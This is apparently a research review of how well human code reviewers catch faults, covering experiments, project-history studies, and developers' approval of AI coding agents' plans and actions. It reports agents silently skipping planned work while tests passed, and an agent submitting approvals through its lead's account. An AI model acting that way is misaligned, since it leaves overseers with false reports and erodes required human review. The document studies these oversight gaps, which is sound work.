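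Time pressure may still have reduced the number of faults found. The data are compatible with anything from a medium-sized fall to a small rise, and Mäntylä and colleagues called the result inconclusive. Students who took longer found more faults, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers suspected that pressure reduces the number of faults found only by shortening the review, not by making people worse at it. The results also differed between sessions. Pressured students found fewer faults in the cash-machine requirements but not in those for the shop. The shop always came second, so this difference could be due to the material or to practice.

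In an earlier experiment, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013) studied people who tested software by hand, some of them under a time restriction. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reports that the restricted testers found fewer faults each but more per hour, and that both differences were highly significant. Several hurried testers together could find about as many faults as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, or 71% more faults with the same effort, though someone then had to remove the duplicates. The two groups did not work in equivalent settings, as the 2014 paper acknowledges, and running a program is a different task from reading a document.

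Later summaries of the 2014 experiment can mislead. In one passage of their review, Kuutila and colleagues write that time pressure "reduced effectiveness in defect detection" (p = 0.342). Elsewhere they correctly say that the difference was not statistically significant. They chose not to use a cut-off for significance, arguing that many weak results pointing the same way can add up to good evidence. That is a reasonable argument for recording the direction of a result, but someone who reads only the sentence about reduced effectiveness will think that the experiment demonstrated a fall. The review's overall tally lists the experiment among three papers in which quality did not fall, because the tally uses the scores for the test cases, which were practically identical in both conditions.

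The experiment also provides little evidence about heavy pressure. Students could earn at most 3.6% of the course points from it. Judging by the averages, they cut their working time from a little over an hour to about 45 minutes, and anyone who felt rushed could take longer and lose a few points. They had no other work waiting. They also had to hand in a list of faults, so they couldn't save time by approving the requirements unread.

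A developer with five changes to review before a release that evening can skip some reviews or rush them until they are useless. Most of the harm from time pressure may come from such reviews, and a classroom experiment would not reveal it. In a survey of 226 people that Kuutila and colleagues cite, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most common answer. Mäntylä and colleagues expected moderate pressure to improve performance and excessive pressure to damage it. They thought their own conditions were close to the best level, so by their own account they did not test the range in which pressure does the most harm.

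The students were also mostly beginners, and 69% of the observations came from people who had never reviewed requirements before the course exercise that prepared them for the experiment. Students with work experience in software found more faults under time pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while the others found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). This pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but studies of accountants, golfers and chess players have found that experts cope better with time pressure than novices. If the same holds for reviewers, results from students may not apply to professionals, even under equally mild pressure.

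### Experience

The experimental evidence that experienced people are better reviewers is weaker than one might expect, partly because experiments often measure experience in years.

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. They used three methods: reading the code, testing the program against its specification, and testing with the aim of running every part of the code. The professionals found the most faults by reading. In one group of students, reading did no better than testing against the specification, and in another all three methods did equally well. Experience may therefore help more with reading code than with testing. However, the experiment was designed to compare methods, not to measure how much better professionals read than students.

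Security flaws are harder to find, because the code may work perfectly until someone attacks it. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. People who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the differences between reviewers may therefore reflect how readily they object rather than how well they tell sound code from faulty code.

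The experiments on size and comments gave broadly similar results. Among Baum and colleagues' participants, the number of faults found had a correlation of 0.24 with years of professional experience and 0.20 with how often people currently reviewed code. It had almost no correlation (0.04) with experience in Java, the language of the code under review. For delocalised faults, the correlation with current reviewing practice was somewhat higher, at 0.31. Current practice also remained a useful predictor after the researchers controlled for reviewing time and working memory, but years of experience did not.

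Spadini and colleagues examined four faults in two code changes. Neither years as a professional developer nor years of reviewing significantly predicted who would find any of the faults, but how often participants currently reviewed code did for one of them. This result is fragile because the analysis covered more than a dozen characteristics with about 40 people per change, but the earlier experiment also pointed to recent practice over seniority.

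Skill can still matter, and two reviewers at Lucent made a noticeable difference, but years of service are a poor way to identify such people. Everyone in these experiments was new to the code, so familiarity with the project could not help anyone. In a company, a long-serving developer's knowledge of the project could matter more than any general talent for reading code. Choosing an AI reviewer by its reputation, without measuring how many faults it catches, would be a mistake similar to judging a human reviewer's skill by years of service.

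### Instructions for reading

A checklist covers what reviewers should look for but usually not how they should read. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the point of view of someone who will work with the code and does part of that person's job while reading.

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) tested both approaches on 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment. The developers took part during a training course that ran three times, with 20 people in each run. Each developer reviewed one piece of code with a checklist and another with perspective-based reading. The pieces were 375 to 915 lines long and had 8 to 16 known faults each. The code's author or another experienced developer had planted most of these faults.

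The one-page checklist had 27 questions, such as whether the program gives every variable a value before using it. For perspective-based reading, half the developers acted as code analysts, who wrote down what each function does and compared this with the specification. The other half acted as testers, who invented test cases and worked out by hand what the code would do with them. The researchers then formed pairs of one analyst and one tester, and counted every fault that at least one of the two had found while working alone.

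Average catch rates for the pairs ranged from 58% to 78%. Perspective-based reading did better in all three runs, by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points according to the published figures. The advantage was statistically clear in two of the runs and in all three combined. The researchers estimated an average effect of 1.08 standard deviations, which is large, but their formula increases the effect when the same teams do well under both methods. Without that adjustment, the effects in the three runs were 0.42, 0.79 and 1.06. Pairs using perspective-based reading also spent less time per fault found.

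The developers trained in groups set by their schedules, not at random. This is unlikely to explain the higher catch rate, because every developer used both methods and the order was randomized by group. Two differences between the methods could account for the improvement, and the experiment did not separate them. Perspective-based reading requires people to produce something, such as a description or a test case, which makes skimming difficult. It also gave the two members of a pair different jobs, while both members of a checklist pair worked through the same 27 questions and may have found many of the same faults.

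Both ideas apply easily to plans. A checklist for the deletion plan might include a check that every deletion has a backup. A reviewer acting as a tester would pick an actual file, such as the billing template, and follow it through the steps, which would make the fault hard to miss. The method depends on choosing a revealing example, because a reviewer who picked a ten-year-old log file would notice nothing wrong.

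### Comments from earlier reviewers

In most online tools, reviewers can see earlier comments. A comment might draw attention to a problem, or it might lead the next reviewer to look for similar problems and overlook everything else. Spadini and colleagues tested this with 85 developers, 73% of whom had at least three years of professional experience.

Each developer reviewed one of two short Java programs containing three faults, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. Some participants saw a comment, supposedly from another reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar faults. The researchers then checked who found the other similar fault and who found the unrelated one.

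In one program, the comment was about a method that didn't check its input for a missing value. Developers rarely look for this because they assume that whoever calls the method has already checked. In the other program, the comment was about an unusual case that the code handled incorrectly, a kind of mistake reviewers normally look for.

| Fault | Found with comment visible | Found without comment |
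|---|---|---|
| Missing check, same kind as comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Unrelated fault in the same program | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Unusual case, same kind as comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Unrelated fault in the same program | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference for the missing check is statistically significant. The paper reports that participants who saw the comment were 12 times more likely to find this fault, but 12 is the odds ratio, and their probability of finding it was about five times as high. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger, although it is very unlikely to be zero.

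Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments act as helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other faults. They have good evidence that comments work as reminders, at least for a kind of fault that people would otherwise ignore, but weaker evidence that comments do not distract. In both programs, people who saw the comment found the unrelated fault somewhat less often. These differences could easily be chance, but groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a moderate drop in detection.

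Participants could not reliably judge how much the comment influenced them. Half of those who saw the comment about the unusual case and then found the similar fault said that the comment had influenced them extremely, but it had no measurable effect on how many people found that fault.

Spadini and colleagues also tested only the most favourable case in this experiment, in which another reviewer had already found a real fault and described it accurately. A mistaken comment might send the next reviewer in the wrong direction, and an earlier approval might lead them to think there is nothing left to find. The code authors' notes at Cisco raise a similar worry.

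## Studies of project histories and escaped faults

Open-source projects keep public records of their changes, reviews and bugs, so researchers can study real faults that reviewers missed. The first large study of this kind found more bugs in code whose reviews had involved little discussion. A replication using the same data found that review records barely improved bug predictions based on the code's size, authors and bug history. Review could still prevent bugs without improving these predictions, because reviewers may give the most attention to risky code, which tends to have more bugs afterwards anyway.

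### From a bug fix back to a review

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues traced bugs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They started with 44,595 changes that entered Mozilla's main code during 2013. Developers there usually put the number of a bug report in the description of a change, so the researchers could match 80% of the changes to a report, and most of those to a review stored with the report.

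The researchers used a method called SZZ, named after its three inventors, to find the changes that had caused bugs. For each line that a bug fix removed or replaced, SZZ looks up the earlier change that last touched it. It discards any of these changes that entered the code after someone had reported the bug, and treats the rest as causes of the bug. If reviewers had approved one of those remaining changes, the researchers counted their reviews as having missed a bug.

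By this count, 54% of 28,127 reviews missed a bug. The true share is probably lower, because Mozilla's bug tracker also holds requests for new features. The researchers could not separate these from bug reports, so they treated every change as a bug fix. When a developer rewrote a line to add a feature, SZZ could wrongly mark the previous change to that line as the cause of a bug. Two earlier studies of Mozilla put the share of bug-causing changes at 30% and 42%.

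SZZ also wrongly picks out some changes that altered only formatting, comments or blank lines. These made up 39 (9%) of the 429 picked-out changes that the researchers checked. It misses some real causes too, because it ignores lines that a fix adds. If a programmer forgot to check for a missing value and the fix only inserts the check, there is no removed line to trace.

Researchers also lose data when they match changes to reviews. At Mozilla, they could not find the right review for 17% of the changes that had a usable bug report, mostly because of wrong dates. They also left out every change of more than 650 lines because they considered most of these to be imported code or mass clean-ups, so the results don't apply to very large reviews.

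Other projects have worse records. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, began with five projects that used Gerrit. This review tool gives each review an identifier and copies that identifier into the finished change. Even so, they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of changes in LibreOffice, an office suite, to reviews, and they dropped both projects.

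### Coverage and participation in Qt, VTK and ITK

The remaining projects were Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. McIntosh and colleagues counted the bugs that developers fixed in each component (a directory of files) in the six months after a release, and tested whether the component's earlier reviews predicted that number. They did not trace individual bugs to their causes, which avoids blaming the wrong change but makes it impossible to connect a bug to a particular review. Their statistical models accounted for other likely influences, such as the component's size, its earlier bugs and the number of people who had changed it.

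They first looked at coverage, the share of changes that anyone had reviewed. Higher coverage was associated with fewer later bugs in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but including coverage did not improve the models for Qt 5.1 or ITK. The published counts are also inconsistent.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later bugs | Other components with later bugs | Coverage improved the model |
|---|---|---|---|
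| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) | Yes |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) | No |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) | Yes |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) | No |

Qt 5.1 had the widest gap in favour of full review, but review coverage explained nothing more after adjusting for other differences. In ITK, the fully reviewed components did worse. Reviewers had looked at 98% of ITK's changes, so many of the other components may not have changed at all, leaving little opportunity for new bugs.

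The Qt 5.0 components with the most bugs included nine that handle serial ports. Reviewers had seen at most 10% of the changes to these nine. But this code began in an experimental area of the project that had lax rules, before Qt adopted Gerrit, so it may have been buggy because it was new and experimental.

McIntosh and colleagues then studied participation in fully reviewed components, of which VTK had too few to analyse. In all three remaining releases, components had more later bugs if more of their changes were accepted without discussion. Changes approved only by their author predicted bugs in Qt 5.0, and hasty reviews did so in Qt 5.1. A review counted as hasty if the approval came sooner than someone reading 200 lines an hour could have finished. This measure includes time when nobody was reading, so it would miss a reviewer who ignored a change for two days and then approved it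 in ten seconds.

The paper's best-known result is that poor participation in review is associated with up to five additional bugs per component. The estimate of five is for Qt 5.0 components in which at least 84% of the changes were approved only by the people who wrote them. The researchers rounded every fraction up, so a prediction of 4.1 bugs became five and a prediction of 0.1 became one.

In a longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2016) added reviewers' expertise. They concluded that coverage, participation and expertise were all significantly linked to software quality.

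### The replication

*Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 2016 analysis of Qt with data from McIntosh and applied the same method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. It compared how much of the variation in later bugs each model explained with and without the review measures. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% with the review measures and 61% without them. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%. In Chrome, the review measures added nothing in four releases and one or two percentage points in the other two.

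The replication confirmed that a component's earlier bugs, its size and the number of people who had worked on it predict later bugs, although size mattered less in Chrome. It did not confirm the original findings about which review measures matter. The table below gives a chi-squared statistic for four of these measures in the models for Qt. A larger value means that the measure contributed more, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant contribution.

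| Review measure | Qt 5.0, original | Qt 5.0, replication | Qt 5.1, original | Qt 5.1, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes approved only by their author | 22* | 7* | under 1 | under 1 |
| Hasty reviews | left out | 4 | 48* | 3 |
| Changes without discussion | 6 | 18* | 3 | 36* |
| Changes without a main author of the component as author or approver | 80* | 33* | 34* | under 1 |

In Qt 5.1, hasty reviews were a strong predictor in the original study and a negligible one in the replication, while changes without discussion went from negligible to strong. The analysts used the same data but made different choices about which overlapping measures to leave out. The original model for Qt 5.0 omitted both the number of earlier bugs and the number of authors. Krutauz and colleagues kept both in the replication, and the number of authors became the strongest predictor. When a model omits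 such a measure, an overlapping review measure can pick up the omitted measure's effect. McIntosh, who discussed the results with them, did not expect review measures to explain more than the traditional ones.

To reduce the role of such choices, Krutauz and colleagues used the data to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which measures depend directly on which others. In the network for Qt and Chrome combined, later bugs in a component depended directly on its earlier bugs, its size and its number of minor authors. Minor authors were people who had each made less than 5% of the component's changes. About 70% of components with at least one minor author had later bugs, compared with 19% of those with none. Review measures were connected to later bugs only through other measures. For example, changes without discussion were common in components with many earlier bugs.

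The results were less clear for Qt alone, where changes without discussion were still directly linked to later bugs. These bugs appeared in 41% of the components with two or more such changes and in 7% of those with none. But a component that changes often will have more undiscussed changes even if people discuss most of them, so the link may partly reflect how often a component changed.

The network is not a causal model, and Krutauz and colleagues did not present it as one. They noted that some of its arrows probably point the wrong way. For example, one arrow goes from the number of revisions during review to the number of minor authors, but it is more plausible that minor authors submit code that needs more revisions.

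The replication is also consistent with reviews preventing bugs. Chrome required a review of every change and Qt reviewed nearly all of them, so the study mostly compared some reviews with others, not review with no review. The models may also hide a benefit of review. If careful reviewers had kept a component in good shape for years, it would have fewer earlier bugs, and in the model, that history would account for its low number of later bugs. The replication does show that records of discussion and approval poorly predict which components will have bugs.

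### Familiarity with the code

In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues looked at how well people knew the code they worked on. They studied two releases of Qt and four of OpenStack, software for running cloud services, and kept only modules in which every change had been reviewed. For each module, they calculated each person's share of the writing and of the reviewing over the previous six months. They counted anyone with 5% or less of both as having little expertise in the module.

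Modules with a larger share of such people were more likely to have bugs after release. This link held in five of the six releases after the researchers accounted for the module's size and how much it had changed. In four releases, modules with more people who had written little but reviewed a lot were less likely to have bugs. This suggests that people learn a module by reviewing it as well as by writing it. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had only reviewed its code.

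The paper's summary describes this as a finding about reviewers without expertise, but the measure also counts people who wrote a change or two, so it can't show whether the bugs came from inexperienced authors or from reviewers who missed them.

The number of contributors may also explain part of the result. At most 19 people can each have more than 5% of a module's changes, so a module with many contributors will almost inevitably have many with a small share. Thongtanunam and colleagues found the two measures overlapped strongly and removed the number of contributors from their models. Krutauz and colleagues later found the number of authors was one of the best predictors of bugs. Unfamiliar reviewers may well miss more, but Thongtanunam and colleagues could have found the same pattern if modules with many contributors have more bugs for other reasons.

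### Workload and reviewing experience

Kononenko and colleagues examined individual reviews at Mozilla. Reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to approve a change that SZZ later identified as the source of a bug, and reviewers who had completed more reviews were less likely to. Both results held for Mozilla as a whole and for each of its three largest modules.

The effects were small. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the published coefficients imply that a reviewer with 10 waiting requests was about 3 percentage points more likely to approve a blamed change than a reviewer with one. A reviewer with 1,000 completed reviews was about 6 points less likely to do so than a reviewer with 10. The model explained only about 13% of the variation. The main model could not separate the effect of experience in the particular module from that of total experience because the two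 overlapped too much.

The size of the change had a larger effect. A change of 100 lines was about 23 percentage points more likely to be blamed for a fault than a change of 10 lines. A long change usually contains more faults to begin with and has more lines that a later fix could touch, so this difference doesn't mean that reviewers found a smaller share of the faults in long changes.

The result for Mozilla's "super reviews" is more persuasive. Changes to Mozilla's core infrastructure needed an additional review by one of about 30 highly experienced developers. Kononenko and colleagues expected these changes to cause more bugs because they affect so much other code, but SZZ identified them as the source of a bug about 14 percentage points less often than otherwise similar changes. The extra review may well have helped, since the risk of the code should have pushed the result the other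 way. The developers who wrote these changes may also have been more skilled or more careful than usual.

### File position and number of files

Rahman and colleagues published the largest study of this kind in September 2026. It covers 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects. The researchers asked whether a file's position in the list, the number of files and the comments on a file predicted later bug fixes.

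For each file in a pull request, the researchers looked at the next pull request that changed the same file, rather than tracing bugs line by line. If the later pull request included a bug-fixing commit (a saved set of edits) that changed the file, they treated the file as having had a bug that reviewers missed. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the developers' descriptions. Two people checked 384 descriptions by hand and agreed with nearly all the labels. That check confirms that the later commits were bug fixes, but not that the bugs were already present when reviewers saw the earlier pull request.

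The researchers found 756,814 cases in which a file changed again, and in 57% of them the next change was a bug fix. The calculation leaves out files that nobody changed again, so 57% is not the share of all files that had bugs.

Of the files listed first in a pull request, 56.7% later had bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment on file order by Fregnan and colleagues, but the relationship is very weak, with a correlation of 0.02 between position and later fixes. Position may not be the cause. Files in position 30 come only from pull requests with at least 30 files, while first files come from pull requests of every size, so the size of the change may also affect the comparison. Alphabetical order may put certain kinds of file first, and the researchers did not control for how complicated each file was or how often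 it changed. In their earlier survey, only 42% of reviewers said that they followed the default order.

The pattern for the number of files was less expected. More than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files later needed a bug fix. The share was 35% in pull requests with ten files and more than 59% in those with over twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them.

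Other explanations are possible. Many small pull requests fix bugs in troublesome code, which is likely to need another fix soon. The deep dip at ten files could also come from a few large projects whose routine updates touch about ten files. The number of files was a weak predictor overall, and the researchers advise against treating ten as a target. The experiment by Baum and colleagues is better evidence about size, because it used changes with known faults.

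Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that reviewers would comment on a given file by about 8.7%. A file with a 50% chance of a comment in a two-file pull request would have about a 29% chance in a twelve-file one. Some of this decline is harmless, because large pull requests often include trivial edits, such as renaming the same function in several files. Still, an approval of a large pull request is weak evidence that anyone looked closely at a particular file.

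### Why comments did not predict fewer bugs

Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment, after accounting for the number of files, and about 6% more comments when they received any. The difference is slight, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if comments were a sign of faults caught.

At Mozilla, changes were less likely to cause bugs when more people had joined the discussion, but in two of the four data sets, changes were more likely to cause bugs when the reviewer had written more comments.

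One reason is that many comments, like most of the issues recorded at Lucent, are not about bugs. A reviewer can also find one fault in a file and miss two others, or read a file carefully and leave no comments because the file is fine.

The other reason is confounding. Complicated code attracts comments and also causes bugs, so comments can look harmful even when they help. Suppose a project has 1,000 simple files and 1,000 complicated ones, and reviewers comment mostly on the complicated ones. Even if comments lower the risk of a later bug in both kinds of file, the commented files could still have bugs more often than the uncommented ones, because most of them are complicated.

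| | Later bugs in files with comments | Later bugs in files without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Complicated files | 320 of 800 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All files | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that comments go with more bugs. Expert reviewers can likewise be associated with more bugs if a project sends them its most dangerous changes. The bias can also make review look more effective than it is, because a team that discusses its changes thoroughly may also write better tests.

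Researchers try to correct for this by comparing components of similar size and history, but size and history are crude measures of risk. An experienced developer may know that a short, rarely changed file needs careful review because it handles payments, but the project's statistics would not show this.

Project histories also record little of what reviewers prevent. If a reviewer notices a fault and the author fixes it before the merge, nobody files a bug report. If reviewers reject a dangerous change, it is missing from Rahman and colleagues' data, which include only merged pull requests. The records therefore can't provide a catch rate, because they omit some of the faults that escaped and almost all of those that reviewers stopped.

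The same difficulty affects comparisons between projects that have adopted AI reviewers and those that have not, and attempts to judge an AI reviewer by how many comments it leaves. A company could avoid much of the problem by choosing at random which changes the AI reviews and then counting the bugs that surface in each group.

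## What people comment on and when they approve

Most review comments concern readability, many approvals come without any comment, and developers who supervise AI agents approve more than 90% of the actions the agents ask to take. These figures don't show whether reviewers are careless, because they don't measure the share of faults that reviewers catch. A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate, so telling them apart requires planting faults or checking individual decisions. In two experiments, people approved most of the dangerous or unwanted actions they were shown.

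### What reviewers write about

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments from different teams. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only a minority of the comments were about defects. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, and the review tools of the time gave them little of the information they needed.

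Other researchers have divided comments into functional defects, which make a program behave wrongly, and maintainability issues, such as unclear names or a confusing structure. About 75% of comments concern maintainability, according to Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) and Beller and colleagues (2014), whom Yang and colleagues cite. In the inspections at Lucent, a similar share (77%) of the issues that required a change concerned readability or coding standards.

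A high share of maintainability comments doesn't mean that reviewers are bad at finding functional defects. Suppose a change has 20 maintainability issues and 2 functional defects, and a reviewer reports 6 of the issues and both defects. Three quarters of the comments are about maintainability, but the reviewer caught every functional defect. If the change had 10 functional defects, the same eight comments would mean the reviewer caught only 20% of them. Some imbalance is also expected because authors usually test their code before review, which exposes functional defects but not problems like unclear names.

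When no test can check the work, people comment more on its content than on its presentation. In the reviews of agent instruction files that Yang and colleagues studied, 25% of human comments pointed out something missing, such as a rule or a command the agent would need, and 8% corrected a factual error. Only 3% were about spelling, formatting or layout. Reviewers of plans may also concentrate on content, because no test can check a plan either.

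### What an approval means

Many teams require approval from someone other than the author before a change can be merged. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this worked at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting automatic dependency updates, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes making its own, and nobody recorded which.

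Approval buttons also can't record conditions. One of the startup's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise be taken as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

A quick approval can be legitimate, for example when there is nothing new to read. Bashi AI's settings cancelled an approval whenever the code on the branch changed, even if the author had only brought the branch up to date with everyone else's work. Such updates caused 29 of 106 cancelled approvals in under three weeks. An engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort".

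When a team requires approval, a reviewer who doesn't respond holds up the change, and the author may start asking for an answer.

Objecting takes more work than approving, because the reviewer has to explain the problem and then read the new version. Agents add to this work because they may alter unrelated code while making a fix. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that every request for a fix meant reviewing the code again. The amount of code also adds to the pressure to approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

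Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what they would do if they still had doubts about a change at the end of a review. 19% said they would block approval if a human had written the change, and 44% if an AI had. But the questionnaire put the two cases side by side, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues that the paper cites, 385 developers decided whether to accept a small revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference, although people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

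### How common empty approvals are

Researchers count reviews that seem superficial in several ways, and the results are easy to mix up. Yang and colleagues cite the first three figures below from earlier studies and draw the last two from their own data on instruction files. "LGTM" stands for "looks good to me".

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 64.7% | Pull requests |
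| "LGTM" approval | 18% | Pull requests |
| Shallow review | 14% | Reviews |
| Sign-off such as "LGTM" that raises no concern | 18.9% | Human comments on changes to instruction files |
| No comment that raises a concern about the instruction file | About 72% | Pull requests that change an instruction file |

Yang and colleagues call the sign-offs in the fourth row rubber stamps, but "LGTM" doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the change. A reviewer who reads a sound change carefully and has nothing to add is also counted as superficial. These rates are therefore weaker evidence that reviewers read little than that they write little.

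The 72% is more informative because it shows what reviewers commented on. In a third of the pull requests, reviewers commented on something, but not on the instruction file. Most of these files were part of a larger change, usually one that included code. A reviewer could similarly discuss a long plan in detail and approve it without considering a deletion in the middle. The 72% may be too low for instruction files in general, because the data set included only pull requests with at least one review comment from someone other than the author.

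### Shortcuts in reviewing plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply let them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the result. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the changes in the plan.

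It is reasonable to skim either the plan or the code if someone reads the other. The danger is that a developer skims both, or that one colleague skims the plan while another skims the code, each relying on the other's check. Skimming is also a poor strategy when the plan ends in deleting files, because the files are gone before anyone can inspect the result.

The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used similar shortcuts. Besides treating the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work, some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some skimmed the agent's summaries for signs of trouble. Several trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Reading every line doesn't help much if the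 reader can't tell good code from bad in that language. This is the problem with understanding that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft.

An experiment by Felder and colleagues shows that tests can miss planned work that an agent did not do. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans, one in the researchers' tool, Waypoint, and one in the standard plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then worked from the 32 plans without supervision, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. But one agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the web and mobile changes in its plan. Agents also failed to carry out 9 of 51 specific commitments that developers had added during review.

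Developers spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with Waypoint, compared with 8 without it, although this includes time the agent spent on revisions. They made more requests, especially for tests and for changes to the software's behaviour. They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a three-question quiz about the project and the plan. Developers may therefore become more confident in a plan without understanding it correspondingly better, though such a short quiz could easily miss a modest improvement. The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped people catch more mistakes, because nobody had planted any in the plans.

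### Approving an agent's actions

Developers approve nearly all the individual actions that agents ask to take. For Claude Code, Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, then 97% in August 2026. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% over one week of use of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

These rates cover only the requests that people saw. Kiro asked for permission before only 15.8% of the agent's actions, so users turned down about 1 in 220 of all actions. Users had switched approvals off from the start in 13.4% of Kiro sessions and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions, so the approval rate partly leaves out the people least inclined to check. Many users also set up rules that let routine commands through, which removes some of the safest requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people had become less careful,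 that agents were making fewer objectionable requests, or that users had changed their rules.

Surveys give a better idea of how people decide. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

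More than three quarters of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people really do this, they could give little scrutiny to hundreds of harmless requests to read a file and still stop a dangerous deletion. But these habits are self-reported, and a deletion that seems to be part of the task would not be unexpected.

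Wu and colleagues asked about both code and actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference could easily be chance, and the groups are too small to tell whether careful code reviewers are considerably more careful about actions or no more careful at all.

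The 61% may also make the problem sound worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved at least one of the survey's seven kinds of action without close review. Someone who checks every deletion but often lets the agent use the internet unchecked is included. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Even 21% is worrying, because an agent that reads a password can expose it without leaving any trace in the code.

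Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it gives a reason to doubt that warning people about incidents will be enough to make them read requests.

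### Why an approval rate does not reveal a catch rate

Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, though it acknowledged that most requests are probably safe. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the approval rate.

The reviewer described at the start of this report checked 1,000 actions and stopped 28, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, for an approval rate of 97.2%. Someone who rejected 2.8% of the actions at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate.

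| | Careful reviewer | Random rejections (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 2.8% |
| Rejected requests that were harmful | 8 of 28 (29%) | 0.3 of 28 (1%) |
| Approved requests that were harmful | 2 of 972 (0.2%) | 9.7 of 972 (1%) |

The reason is that a rejection rate combines two kinds of decision. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

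rejection rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 1% of requests are harmful and a reviewer rejects 2.8% of all requests, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on *f*, the share of harmless requests the reviewer rejects. The catch rate is 0% if *f* is about 2.8% and 100% if *f* is about 1.8%, a difference of only one percentage point.

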